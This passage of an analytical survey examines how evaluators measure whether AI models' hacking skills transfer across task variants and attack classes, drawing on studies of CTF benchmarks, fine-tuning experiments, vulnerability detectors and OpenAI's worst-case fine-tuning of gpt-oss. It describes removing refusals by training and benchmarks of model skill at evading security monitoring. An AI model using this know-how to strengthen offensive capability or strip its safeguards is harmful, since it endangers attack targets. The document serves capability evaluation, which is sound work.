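The first three changes are *semantics-preserving*: they alter a program's text but not its behaviour. A drop in performance after a change of tools is harder to interpret, because the new tools may be more awkward for anyone to use. The evaluator would need to confirm that a solution with the new tools takes about as much effort as one with the original tools.

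### Evolve-CTF

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) presents Evolve-CTF, a tool that makes such changes to challenges written in Python. It turns each challenge into a task family of 24 versions, including the original. There are six options for what to add to the code: loops, conditional statements, functions, comments, a smaller amount of all four, or nothing. Each option comes with or without renaming everything in the original code, and with or without a final pass through an obfuscator, which makes code hard to read. The tool uses each challenge's reference solution to check that the versions remain solvable.

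The researchers began with 38 challenges from two public collections, Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Models available at the time reliably solved 21 of them and almost never solved the rest. After removing challenges that the tool couldn't process or check, the researchers had 16. They tested nine models, four of them also at a high reasoning setting, for a total of 13 configurations. Each configuration attempted every version five times, with 200,000 tokens and three guesses at the flag per attempt. The total was 24,960 attempts, or 1,040 for each kind of change.

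| Change to the original | Attempts solved | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 96.7–99.3% |
| New names | 97.3% | 95.8–98.9% |
| Added comments | 97.0% | 95.1–98.9% |
| Added conditional statements | 95.1% | 93.0–97.2% |
| Added functions | 94.3% | 91.9–96.8% |
| Added loops | 88.5% | 85.4–91.5% |
| Added loops, new names | 81.2% | 76.9–85.4% |
| All four additions | 64.0% | 58.9–69.2% |
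| All four additions, new names | 55.7% | 50.3–61.1% |
| Obfuscation | 28.4% | 22.8–33.9% |

Renaming alone lowered performance by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance. It seems to have had a larger effect in cluttered code, lowering performance by about seven points once the tool had added loops and about eight once it had added all four kinds of material. Perhaps meaningful names help a model tell the real program from the clutter, though it can manage without them when the program is short.

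Combining the additions hurt performance far more than any one kind did alone. Length alone probably doesn't explain this, because the tool limited each addition to keep the combined version about as long as a version with only one kind. The models had to search harder, making 8,776 tool calls on the combined versions compared with 4,440 on the originals. They also used the text-search command grep 1,786 times, having hardly used it before.

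Across the experiment, 97.9% of failures came from reaching the token limit and only 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags. The changes mostly made the models slower, so the 64% could be well below what the same models would achieve with a higher token limit.

High reasoning settings made little difference. Gemini 3 Pro did best overall. The newest models in the experiment date from December 2025, so current models may do better on the harder versions.

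### Did obfuscation test the same skill?

The obfuscator renames everything, encrypts the text inside the program and compresses the result. The average solve rate of 28.4% overstates how well the models handled this. In three of the 16 challenges, a model can get the flag by running the supplied script without reading the source code, so changing the code can't reveal much. Nearly every model solved every version of those three. If the models always solved them, their solve rate on the other 13 fell from about 98% to about 12%.

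The model now has to recognise that the code is compressed and write a program to unpack it before solving the original challenge, so even a drop that large isn't clear evidence that the skill didn't carry over. Honarvar and colleagues compared two attempts by DeepSeek V3.2 at the same obfuscated challenge. In one, the model unpacked the code and solved the rest fairly easily. In the other, a syntax error broke its unpacking script, and it had used up most of its tokens by the time it wrote a correct one.

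A person who could solve the original might also get stuck at the unpacking. An evaluator could test unpacking separately to find out how much of the drop it explains. Suppose a model unpacks the code in 15% of attempts and solves readable versions 98% of the time. We'd then expect it to solve about 15% of the obfuscated versions even if its original skill carried over perfectly, so failure to unpack would explain nearly all of a drop to 12%. If it unpacked the code in 60% of attempts and still scored 12%, something besides unpacking would also be lowering its score. The researchers don't report such a test. Their obfuscation result is good evidence that these models struggled to unpack code within the budget, but poor evidence about whether the skill they had used on the originals transferred.

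The originals were also easy. One requires removing a line that makes the program exit, and another requires changing a command so that the program prints hidden code instead of running it. Choosing challenges that models already solved was reasonable, since a score near zero has little room to fall. But we can't infer from the 97% for renamed versions how renaming would affect a challenge that models only sometimes solve.

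### The same network with new addresses

Ondřej and colleagues made an even smaller change in NetSecGame, a simulator in which an agent has 100 steps to find data on a company network and copy it to an outside machine. Agents trained on five versions of the network and were then tested on a sixth with different addresses. The results varied greatly between types of agent.

| Agent | Preparation | Games won on the sixth version |
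|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 6.0% |
| DQN, two variants | Reinforcement learning on descriptions that leave out addresses | 2–3% |
| DDQN | Reinforcement learning on full descriptions, including addresses | 0% |
| Reptile | Training, then practice on the sixth version | 2.8% |
| MAML | Training, then practice on the sixth version | 40.0% |
| Conceptual agent | Reinforcement learning with each machine described by its role | 65.5% |
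| LLM-BERT | A prompted language model, with smaller models trained on records of play | 51.6% |
| ReAct | A prompted language model with no training in the game | 95.1% |

DDQN is the agent mentioned earlier that failed once the addresses changed. There is good evidence that it did not recognise the same network under different addresses. When the researchers plotted its representations of one network under four address ranges, they found four separate clusters. But the size of the drop in performance is uncertain, because the paper reports a 100% win rate for DDQN in training and later reports that it won no games on a familiar version. If the later figure is right, DDQN could not win even before the addresses changed.

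The DQN agents won 25% and 35% of games when they trained and played on the same version. They did worse than random choice on the sixth version, although the network descriptions they received contained no addresses to memorise. Something else they learned in training must have failed to transfer, but the paper doesn't establish what.

Describing machines by role helped a lot. The conceptual agent might store a machine as "a host I control with this port open", a description that still fits when the machine's address changes. The agent needed 331,000 training games and reached a 95% win rate in four of its five training runs, so it probably lost some of its skill on the sixth version too.

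MAML and Reptile are designed to adapt quickly, so the researchers let them update on the sixth version before the scored games. For MAML, this included 150 practice games. Its 40% result therefore measures how well it learns a new version with a little practice, whereas the other trained agents were scored without any training on that version.

### Why the prompted model is a poor comparison

ReAct's score doesn't measure transfer from the five training versions, because the agent never trained on them. It also had advantages the small trained agents lacked. Its language model, gpt-oss-120b, had knowledge from pretraining and used far more computation per decision, and its prompt included the rules, examples of valid actions and the agent's last ten moves.

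A fairer test would fine-tune one language model on the five versions, then compare it with the original model on one of those versions and on the sixth. LLM-BERT comes closest, but it uses gpt-oss-120b, which was not trained on the game, to analyse each situation before its smaller trained models choose an action. Its win rate hardly changed on the sixth version, but much of that consistency may come from gpt-oss-120b.

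LLM-BERT's win rate held steady, but its wins took an average of 29.2 steps on the new version, compared with 12.9 on the familiar one. Evaluators who record only wins would miss this difference, just as those who record only the solve rate would miss the doubling of tool calls in Evolve-CTF. The study tested only one new set of addresses, so the results might differ somewhat with another set.

### Earlier trouble with vulnerability detectors

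Researchers met these problems years before language models could carry out attacks. They had trained models to detect security flaws in functions, which are small units of a program. In *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection*, Chakraborty, Krishna and colleagues (2020) examined four such detectors with reported accuracies of up to 95%. The detectors' performance fell by about 73% on average on code from real projects, and was still about 54% below the reported results after they were retrained on real code. The researchers found that up to 68% of the data in existing work were duplicates, and that the detectors had learned irrelevant details such as variable names.

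These drops don't measure transfer alone, because several things changed at once. Flaws are much rarer in real code, which by itself lowers *precision*, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. A detector that catches 80% of flawed functions and raises false alarms on 10% of sound ones has a precision of 89% if half the functions are flawed, but 30% if only one in 20 is.

Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, found an even larger gap. They used the F1 score, which is high only when a detector finds most of the flaws and most of what it flags is really flawed. A model with seven billion parameters scored 68.26% on an older dataset, BigVul, but 3.09% on their new one, PrimeVul. For PrimeVul, they removed duplicates, split the data by date and improved the labels. Only about a quarter of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul really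 were, so even the high score mostly reflected agreement with bad labels.

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested six detectors on the same functions after rewriting them in 11 ways that preserved their behaviour. Accuracy on their main dataset fell by only 2.5 percentage points on average, from 65.7%. Renaming lowered accuracy by about one point or less, but reordering a function's inputs lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector.

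Adding rewritten code to the training data recovered about two-thirds of the detectors' lost performance when training and test used the same kind of rewrite. When the kinds differed, the detectors did worse than with no rewritten training code. An evaluator testing a language model on renamed programs would therefore want to know whether its developer had trained it on renamed programs. If so, a pass may only show that the model has learned to ignore names.

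Risse and Böhme's most revealing test used a small change that should alter the answer. They paired vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and asked the detectors to tell them apart. Average accuracy was 43.4%, below the 50% expected from guessing. This figure is less reliable because Ding and colleagues later judged only 36% of the dataset's vulnerable labels correct. At that rate, a perfect detector would score about 68%, because it would correctly call both functions in each mislabelled pair not vulnerable and be marked wrong on one of them. But bad labels don't easily explain a score below 50%.

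Later studies have had mixed results. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that most models lost some performance on equivalent code, but UniXcoder lost only 0.1% on average. It had lost 4.3 points in Risse and Böhme's main experiment, more than any other detector. Robustness probably depends on the training data and the chosen rewrites as well as on the model.

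*SoK* (2025) tested six large language models and an older kind of model against changes designed to mislead them. Renaming misled all of them, and accuracy on ordinary code was a poor predictor of robustness. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that obfuscation sometimes improved detection by removing misleading clues. Like a drop in detection, such an improvement is evidence that a detector isn't following the program's logic, since one that did would gain nothing from losing those clues. Coding agents detected more flaws than general-purpose models, but obfuscation still helped them in some cases and hurt them in others.

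The agents in Evolve-CTF may have handled renaming better because they could run the program and check their guesses, whereas a detector usually has to judge from the text. Their challenges were also easy, and the new names were random rather than chosen to deceive.

### How much a pass or a failure proves

Three models might solve the same challenge in different ways. The first has memorised the exact program and its answer. The second has learned the method from hundreds of write-ups of similar challenges. The third could work out a method for a kind of flaw it had never seen. Renaming the variables may make the first model fail, but the other two should still pass because the underlying solution is the same.

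Suppose the model that remembers the program passes the renamed version 20% of the time and the other two pass 97% of the time. A failure is then about 27 times as likely from the first model as from either of the others (80% against 3%). A pass is only about five times as likely from one of the others as from the first (97% against 20%), and it doesn't distinguish between those two. Passing 23 altered versions doesn't distinguish between them either, because the versions all share one solution and so aren't 23 independent tasks.

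If a model solves a task but fails after a trivial change to it, that is strong evidence against transfer, provided that the altered task is still solvable, takes about the same effort and the model has enough budget to solve it. Success on the altered task makes it less likely that the model is simply recalling the text, but it is weak evidence for transfer because a model can pass every version of a challenge and still know only one way to attack.

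## Training on one set of tasks and testing on another

Researchers can train an existing model further on tasks they have chosen, then test it on tasks they kept back, to find out whether it can go beyond the kinds of attack it has practised. This is the most direct test of transfer because the researchers control what the added training contains.

Ondřej and colleagues trained agents on a simulated network and changed its addresses for the test. The experiment is more complicated with a language model, which has already learned a good deal about security in pretraining, so researchers have to separate what their own training added from what the model could already do.

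### Setting up the experiment

Take a researcher who wants to know whether practice on SQL injection helps a model with command injection. The experiment might go as follows:

1. Choose a base model, and measure its solve rate on both kinds of task with a fixed scaffold and budget.
2. Put most of the SQL injection tasks in the training set. Hold back the rest, along with all the command injection tasks.
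3. Remove near-copies of the held-out tasks from the training set, including tasks with a different story but the same solution.
4. Train the model, then measure both solve rates again in the same way.
5. Train a second copy of the base model on equally many agent tasks that have nothing to do with security, such as organising files or repairing spreadsheets. Measure this copy, the *control*, on the same security tasks.

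The researcher holds back some SQL injection tasks because the score on the training tasks would partly reflect memorisation. The researcher also shouldn't use the held-out tasks to decide when to stop training. Researchers often save several versions of a model as it trains and keep the one that scores best on a *validation set*. That best score is partly luck, so the final measurement needs different tasks.

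The control is needed because training on security tasks also teaches a model general agent skills, such as issuing valid commands, reading long outputs and recovering from errors. These skills could raise its score on command injection even if it learned nothing about security. For a fair comparison, the control's tasks should be about as long and hard as the security tasks and use the same scaffold.

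### The transfer ratio

The *transfer ratio* is the gain on held-out tasks divided by the gain on tasks of the trained type:

transfer ratio = (held-out score after − before) ÷ (trained-type score after − before)

Suppose training raises the solve rate from 20% to 60% on new SQL injection tasks and from 15% to 25% on command injection tasks. The gains are 40 and 10 percentage points, so the ratio of the second gain to the first is 0.25.

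If the control gains 7 points on command injection, only 3 of the 10 points are specific to security training. If it also gains 8 points on SQL injection, security training accounts for 32 of the 40 points there, and the security-specific ratio is 3 ÷ 32, or about 0.09. This subtraction assumes that the benefits of general agent practice and security practice add up, which may not be quite true.

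A ratio of 0.25 can understate how much skill carried over, because command injection tasks might be harder or leave less room for improvement. The researcher can check by training another copy of the base model directly on command injection, with some tasks held back for testing. If direct training gains only 12 points, SQL injection practice provided most of the available improvement, whereas a gain of 45 would mean that little carried over. The ratio also becomes unstable when the gain on the trained task type is small, so a report should give all four solve rates alongside it.

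Chance alone can easily produce gains of this size. With 100 command injection tasks, one attempt at each and independent results, the 95% margin of error on the 10-point gain is about 11 points. The researcher would need about 1,500 tasks to reduce the margin on the 3-point difference from the control to 3 points. Two training runs on the same data can also produce somewhat different models, so the researcher should ideally repeat the training as well as the test.

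### Reinforcement learning on synthetic cryptography

Muzsai, Imolai and Lukács (2025), in *Improving LLM Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges*, wrote a program that generates cryptography challenges. The program picks one of 50 types of challenge, chooses random settings such as the key, and encrypts a random flag. A language model adds a short story. They generated 5,000 challenges for training and checked 50 more by hand for testing.

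The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and let it run Python code up to four times per attempt. Each of about 250 training steps used four challenges, with eight attempts at each. A correct flag earned 1 point, code that ran without error earned 0.5, and a valid tool request or answer format earned less. The researchers trained only on easy challenges because, when they included harder ones, correct flags were so rare that the model learned to earn only the smaller rewards.

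The researchers trained three versions of the model, one with hints, one without, and one with hints only in the first half of training. They tested each on the synthetic challenges and two outside collections: picoCTF, a public set of 120 challenges in six categories, and AICrypto, a set of 135 multiple-choice questions about cryptography. The table gives the share of tasks on which at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

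| Training | Synthetic challenges | picoCTF | AICrypto questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% | 4% |
| With hints | 90% | 18% | 4% |
| Without hints | 88% | 8% | 3% |
| Hints at first | 90% | 18% | 19% |

The gain on synthetic challenges is very large, but its exact size is uncertain. The paper's introduction gives the starting score as 35% instead of 10%. The 10% matches the model's score on all 50 test challenges, but the researchers describe the later scores as results on the easy ones. If the 10% does cover all 50, part of the gain comes from an easier test. With a starting score of 35%, the version trained without hints gained 53 points instead of 78.

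Counting a challenge as solved after one success in eight attempts also overstates the model's reliability. The share of challenges it solved in at least five of eight attempts rose from 2% to between 14% and 24%.

Much of what the model learned was probably how to run code and follow an answer format, which helps with almost any agent task, rather than cryptography. At first, it often wrote working code and then made up an answer without running it. During training, the share of attempts with code that ran without error rose from about 39% to 56%, and the share with a correctly formatted answer rose from about 40% to nearly 80%. Correct flags rose from 10% to 30%. Without a control trained on, say, arithmetic puzzles, we can't tell how much of the improvement required practice on cryptography.

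### How many picoCTF challenges could the agent attempt?

Muzsai and colleagues present the picoCTF result as evidence of transfer to a much broader range of problems, but their agent could properly attempt only 25 of the 120 challenges. The other 95 came with files such as compiled programs, network recordings and images, which the agent could not process efficiently.

The reported percentages are presumably shares of all 120 challenges, since 18% isn't a possible score out of 25 (four solves would be 16% and five would be 20%). If so, the two better versions each solved about 22 challenges, up from about nine before training. That gain of about 13 is probably larger than chance alone would produce. The version trained without hints gained only about one, even though it was the most reliable on the synthetic challenges. The team reports a single run of each kind of training, so it's hard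 to say whether the hints made the difference.

The 95 unsuitable challenges make the transfer ratio hard to interpret. If the gain on synthetic challenges was 80 points, the 11-point gain over all 120 challenges gives a ratio of about 0.14. If all 13 extra solves came from the 25 suitable challenges, the gain on those was 52 points and the ratio was 0.65. The lower ratio partly reflects the agent's trouble with files, which has little to do with whether its cryptography skills transferred.

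The unsuitable challenges also weaken the claim of broad transfer. The researchers don't break the results down by category, and the challenges that need no files and can be solved with a short Python script are probably mostly cryptography and simple encoding. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that practice on generated puzzles helped with similar puzzles written by people, but little evidence of transfer to web attacks, reverse engineering or exploiting compiled programs.

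The AICrypto result is weaker still. Each question has four to eight options. If only one is right, eight random guesses would include it 66% to 90% of the time, depending on the number of options. A model that scores 4% or even 19% must therefore usually be failing to give an answer in an acceptable form. The researchers hadn't adapted the instructions to multiple-choice questions and still asked the model for a flag. The 15-point gain could easily come from better formatting.

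### Training on records from real competitions

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on challenges that people had written for competitions. They collected 6,188 write-ups covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions. Most of the original systems were no longer running, so the team used one language model to play the competitor and a second to imitate the computer's responses. The second model had the write-up and the flag, and could give hints when the competitor got stuck. The team kept 9,464 records in which the competitor recovered the flag.

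The same researchers later ran real challenges for CTF-Dojo, the collection described earlier. Two *teacher* models solved 274 of its 658 challenges, sometimes with a write-up as a hint. Zhuo and colleagues removed the hints from the resulting records and kept at most two records per challenge, leaving 486 records.

Both studies fine-tuned Qwen3, a family of open models, and tested it on the same three collections. The table gives results for the largest version, which has 32 billion parameters.

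| Test set | Challenges | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 65.9% | 82.4% | 83.5% |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 4.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% |
| Cybench | 40 | 5.0% | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| All | 323 | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The model solved about 71 challenges before training, 108 after training with Cyber-Zero, and 103 after training with CTF-Dojo. Smaller Qwen3 models also improved. The gains appear on all three collections, so they are unlikely to be a quirk of one test.

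*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) credits this team's work with better generalisation across several CTF benchmarks. That is accurate, but all three benchmarks contain the same broad categories of challenge as the training data. The results therefore show that practice on some competitions helps with others, but not whether practice on one attack class helps with another.

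We can't calculate a transfer ratio for either study, because neither reports the gain on held-back challenges from its own training collection. Neither has a purpose-built non-security control, which matters because the students may have learned their teachers' general way of working at a command line. DeepSeek-V3, which generated all the Cyber-Zero records, solved 30.3% of the test challenges, and the largest student solved slightly more. Training another copy of Qwen3 on DeepSeek-V3's records of non-security tasks would help separate agent habits from security skill.

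Cyber-Zero also tested whether more varied training improves transfer. Using all the training challenges instead of a tenth of them raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score on InterCode-CTF from 58.2% to 73.6%. The paper attributes this gain to the greater variety, but every challenge had three training records, so the model also received about ten times as much data. The amount of data can matter on its own, since increasing the number of records per challenge from one to three, with the same challenges, raised the model's score on NYU CTF Bench from 5.7% to 9.9%.

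CTF-Dojo randomised details of its challenge environments, such as file locations and port numbers, and added irrelevant code. With four attempts per challenge, these changes raised the number of challenges one teacher model solved from 169 to 211. The paper interprets this as evidence that varied environments produce more transferable strategies. But the challenges counted were in the training collection, and the teacher wasn't being trained. To test the interpretation, researchers could train one student model on records from fixed environments and another on the same number of records from varied ones, then compare the two on held-out challenges.

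### Did the competitions overlap?

To limit overlap between training and test data, Cyber-Zero excluded write-ups from the competitions that its test sets cover. CTF-Dojo removed individual challenges that appeared in its tests, three of them by hand, but kept other challenges from some of the same competitions.

NYU CTF Bench takes its challenges from the CSAW competitions of 2017 to 2023, and the published list of CTF-Dojo challenges includes CSAW events from 2017, 2020 and 2021. The teacher models solved nine of the CSAW challenges on that list. They also solved three from HKCERT 2022, and Cybench takes some of its tasks from HKCERT competitions. Together, these 12 challenges supplied at most 24 of the 486 training records.

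The 12 overlapping challenges are a small share of the total, but the gains are also small in absolute terms. After CTF-Dojo training, the largest model solved about 11 more challenges on NYU CTF Bench and five more on Cybench. If all 12 were copies of test challenges, and the model solved each one only because it had trained on it, they could explain nine of the 11 extra solves and three of the five. This is unlikely, since the team checked for shared challenges, but comparing the files one by one could rule it out.

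This overlap can't explain the gain on InterCode-CTF, where the model solved about 16 more challenges. InterCode-CTF draws its challenges from picoCTF. The CTF-Dojo list includes 17 challenges from picoCTF 2019, but the teachers solved none of them. Cyber-Zero is also reassuring because it excluded whole competitions and still produced about 17 more solves on NYU CTF Bench. But it used almost 20 times as many records, so the two gains aren't directly comparable.

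Excluding a competition from training doesn't remove its task families, and a collection of 4,610 challenges probably contains many with the same solutions as test challenges. Exclusion also doesn't remove what the base model saw in pretraining. Measuring the model before and after training accounts for only some of this exposure. Before training, an agent may partly remember a write-up but fail because it can't operate the tools. If training teaches it to use them, it can apply the remembered solution, and the resulting gain doesn't come from newly learned security skill.

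### Why the coding agents did badly

Cyber-Zero also tested two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to fix software problems. They resemble a non-security control because they had been trained on long agent tasks but not on hacking. Their solve rates across the three collections appear below, next to those of ordinary Qwen2.5 models of the same size.

| Model | Before Cyber-Zero training | After |
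|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| Coding agent, 7 billion | 0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| Coding agent, 32 billion | 12.7% | 26.3% |

The researchers conclude that the skills needed for debugging and completing code don't transfer to security, but their own observations suggest a narrower conclusion. When they read the smaller coding agent's attempts, they found basic failures to follow instructions, and an agent that can't follow instructions will score zero however much it knows about security.

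Once the coding agents had received the same security training as the ordinary models, the gap in scores almost disappeared. This suggests that the earlier coding practice had made the agents worse at working in an unfamiliar setup, and that security training largely reversed the effect. The coding practice still gave them no visible advantage, which counts against the idea that any coding practice improves hacking. But the result concerns two models with narrow training, and it is unclear which ordinary models they were compared with. *Cyber-Zero* calls the ordinary models Qwen2.5-Instruct, while the CTF-Dojo paper gives the same scores for Qwen2.5-Coder, the version from which the coding agents were made.

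This result also shows how a bad control can exaggerate the gain specific to security. The ordinary 32-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points from security training, while the coding agent of that size scored about 10 points below the ordinary model. Using the coding agent as the control would mean subtracting −10 from 5, which gives a security-specific gain of about 15 points, three times the actual gain. Before relying on the subtraction, researchers should therefore check that the control improves on held-out tasks of its own kind, in the same scaffold as the security tests.

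### OpenAI's attempt to train a more dangerous model

Anyone can download and retrain an open-weight model, so testing the released version doesn't show what an attacker could train it to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b as capable as possible in cybersecurity and, separately, in biology before its release. They used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods and assumed an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars.

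For cybersecurity, the team collected public CTF challenges, trained the model on the high-school, university and uncategorised ones, and held out the professional ones for the final test. It used Cybench to decide when to stop training, after dropping a few challenges that overlapped with its other sets. It also tested the model on five cyber ranges.

This design is better than those above because it used separate challenges for deciding when to stop training and for the final test, and because it tested generalisation both to harder challenges and to longer operations. But the professional challenges were public, so they were held out only from the added training. Write-ups of them may have been in gpt-oss's pretraining data.

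The fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b still did worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High", the level of cyber capability at which it requires stronger safeguards. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level even after fine-tuning.

That conclusion concerns how capable the model became, which was the right question for a decision about release, but it doesn't show how well the training transferred. A model could end up less capable than o3 because it learned little from the training challenges, or because it learned a lot from them that didn't carry over to other tasks. Wallace and colleagues expected no dramatic change in general capabilities, since gpt-oss had already had extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks. For cybersecurity, they also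 briefly tried fine-tuning on example solutions and improving the scaffold, and found that both helped very little. Fine-tuning on examples helped Qwen3 a good deal in the studies above, perhaps because those models had more left to learn about working as agents.

Refusals can also distort any before-and-after test of a commercial model. gpt-oss refuses some dangerous requests, so training it to comply could make it look more skilled when it has only become willing to answer. In one biology test, the released model scored zero because it refused. The researchers therefore trained a separate version only to stop refusing. Comparing that version with the fully trained one gives a better estimate of what the domain training added.

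METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. It had asked OpenAI to distinguish failures due to refusal from those due to lack of ability, and it considered that OpenAI had done so. OpenAI reported adopting nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including two of the six that called for additional evaluations and benchmarks. The review covered the methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities and didn't assess the model as a whole.

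### Did frontier models learn to hack from general training?

Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to general improvements rather than explicit training, whereas OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.3-Codex to find vulnerabilities.

If Anthropic's account is right, transfer between quite different kinds of task can be very strong, and a developer could produce a capable hacking model without meaning to. Wallace and colleagues similarly note that dangerous capabilities could be a by-product of fine-tuning for benign ones, such as general science or cybersecurity skills. But a model that was "not explicitly trained" to hack may still have had a lot of relevant practice, because a large collection of programming tasks will probably include many that involve finding memory errors, checking user input or repairing known vulnerabilities. The poor results of the SWE-agent-LM models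 don't refute Anthropic's account, since those models were far smaller and their training much narrower.

A developer could test the claim by taking one pretrained model and training three copies with equal amounts of computing:

- The *general* copy trains on coding and reasoning tasks, with security tasks removed.
- The *mixed* copy trains on the same kinds of task, with a share of them replaced by security tasks.
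- The *security* copy trains only on security tasks.

The developer would then test all three copies on held-out security tasks, with refusals removed. Suppose the pretrained model scores 20% and the mixed copy scores 55%. If the general copy scores 50%, general training alone added 30 points, compared with 35 for the mixture, and the claim looks right. If the general copy scores only 25%, most of the improvement depended on security practice. The security copy's results would show whether concentrated practice works better than general or mixed training, or whether it produces a narrow skill that fails on longer tasks.

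It is hard to decide which tasks to remove from training, because some ordinary programming work also teaches skills that are useful for attacks. Repairing a memory error, for example, teaches a model to recognise a flaw that an attacker could exploit. The developer could train two copies of the model on general tasks, excluding only explicit exploitation tasks for the first, and excluding vulnerability repair and memory debugging as well for the second. If the second copy did much worse on the offensive cyber tests, the skill would have come largely from work closely related to security, and it would be misleading to attribute it to general reasoning.

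All of these copies would still have been pretrained on the same security material. Measuring the effect of that material would require pretraining models with and without it, which is far more expensive. Wallace and colleagues made a rough comparison of this kind in biology. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets when pretraining gpt-oss, but not when pretraining o4-mini, a model of similar general ability. After the researchers removed refusals from both models, the two performed similarly on biology tests, and the researchers concluded that the reduction had made little difference. The result is only weak evidence of what a model could do without the material, because half of it remained and the two models may have differed in other ways.

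## Comparing results across kinds of attack and stages of an attack

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they usually can't tell which attack classes are new to it. They can still test the model and its successor on each class separately. A model's solve rates for each class make up its *profile*, and comparing the two profiles shows whether the newer model improved on every class or only on some.

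### An average can hide a class with no progress

Irregular used its Atomic Challenges, 22 short tasks in three domains, to compare GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing Muse Spark 1.1 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the network tasks involve mapping networks and dealing with equipment such as firewalls; vulnerability research and exploitation includes reverse engineering, cryptography and writing exploits; and the evasion tasks involve staying hidden from existing security and monitoring tools. Irregular keeps these tasks private and designs them to avoid overlap with public collections, according to its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*.

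| Domain | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

If we weight the three domains equally, Sol averages 77% and Astra 84%. Astra hardly improved at evasion, but a reader who saw only the averages would think it was somewhat better at attacks in general. The averages may also understate its progress elsewhere, because a model can't score above 100%.

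Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. It averaged 100% in the other two domains, so the two challenges it never solved must both be in evasion. Irregular doesn't report how many challenges test evasion. If there were six, Astra's 52% average in evasion would mean that it averaged 78% on the four it could solve.

The changes that made Astra better at finding and exploiting flaws seem to have barely improved its ability to evade detection. The skills may not have transferred, but OpenAI might also have trained Astra on both and succeeded only with the first.

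Totals can mislead in the same way as averages. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested models on 12 flaws in smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and added up the simulated money each model stole. Claude Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model, largely because it was the only one to exploit all 12 flaws. A few valuable contracts can therefore decide the ranking, even if the models do equally well on the rest.

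### Broad progress can have a dull explanation

Suppose two developers each release a new model, and both models gain 20 points in each of four attack classes. The first developer trained only on web flaws, so its model's gains in the other three classes are transfer. The second trained on all four classes, so its model may have learned each one separately. An outsider who doesn't know what each model was trained on can't tell from the gains which one generalises.

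Better general agent skills can also raise scores in every class at once. Irregular leaves some skills out of its taxonomy because they aren't specific to cybersecurity, although they commonly limit models' performance on attacks. In a training experiment, a control accounts for general skills. Evaluators who can't train a control could add long non-security tasks to the profile. A similar gain on those tasks would suggest that general skill explains much of the improvement.

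A flat score on a class where the model had room to improve is more informative. Either the developer trained on that class and the training failed, or it didn't and the gains from other classes didn't carry over. In both cases, unless refusals or faulty tests explain the flat score, the model's improvement wasn't general enough to cover that class.

### Where to draw the line between classes

An evaluator can divide attacks by type of flaw, by the software they target or by the stage of an intrusion.

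| Basis for classes | Examples | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw | SQL injection, memory errors | The same type can require different methods in different programs |
| Software domain | Browsers, operating-system kernels | Two domains can contain much the same flaw |
| Stage | Breaking in, spreading, avoiding detection | One task often covers several stages |

If evaluators draw the boundaries between classes of attack too finely, transfer looks easy. Suppose an evaluator treats SQL injection in login forms and SQL injection in search boxes as two classes. After practice on login forms, a model's score rises from 20% to 60% on new login forms and from 20% to 58% on search boxes. The transfer ratio is high, at 38 ÷ 40, or 0.95, because nearly the same attack works on both. With command injection as the second class, the ratio in the earlier example was 0.25. If the boundaries are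 too coarse, a single class such as "web attacks" could hide a complete failure on command injection.

Evaluators can check a boundary between two classes by taking a working solution from one and seeing how much a security expert has to change to make it work in the other. If small edits are enough, the two classes should probably be one. Evaluators should also set the boundaries before they see the results, since they could otherwise choose whichever grouping makes progress look broadest.

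A task also needs to belong clearly to one class. Irregular designs its vulnerability challenges to exclude other routes, such as logging in with stolen credentials, so that a pass requires exploiting a flaw. Realistic tasks are harder to assign to a single class. Al-Kaswan and colleagues sorted the skills needed for their ten machines into six categories, but every machine required skills from at least two categories, and eight involved web exploitation. A machine's overall score therefore can't show which category the agent struggled with.

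The researchers gave partial credit for reaching checkpoints in each challenge, such as finding a password or gaining administrator rights, which at least separates the stages of an attack. Agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps. Some gained an ordinary user account and then searched for the flag without first trying to get administrator rights. The checkpoints came from published write-ups, so an agent that found a different route could lose credit for real progress, although the researchers saw no such case in the runs they checked by hand.

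### How ExploitBench grades an attack

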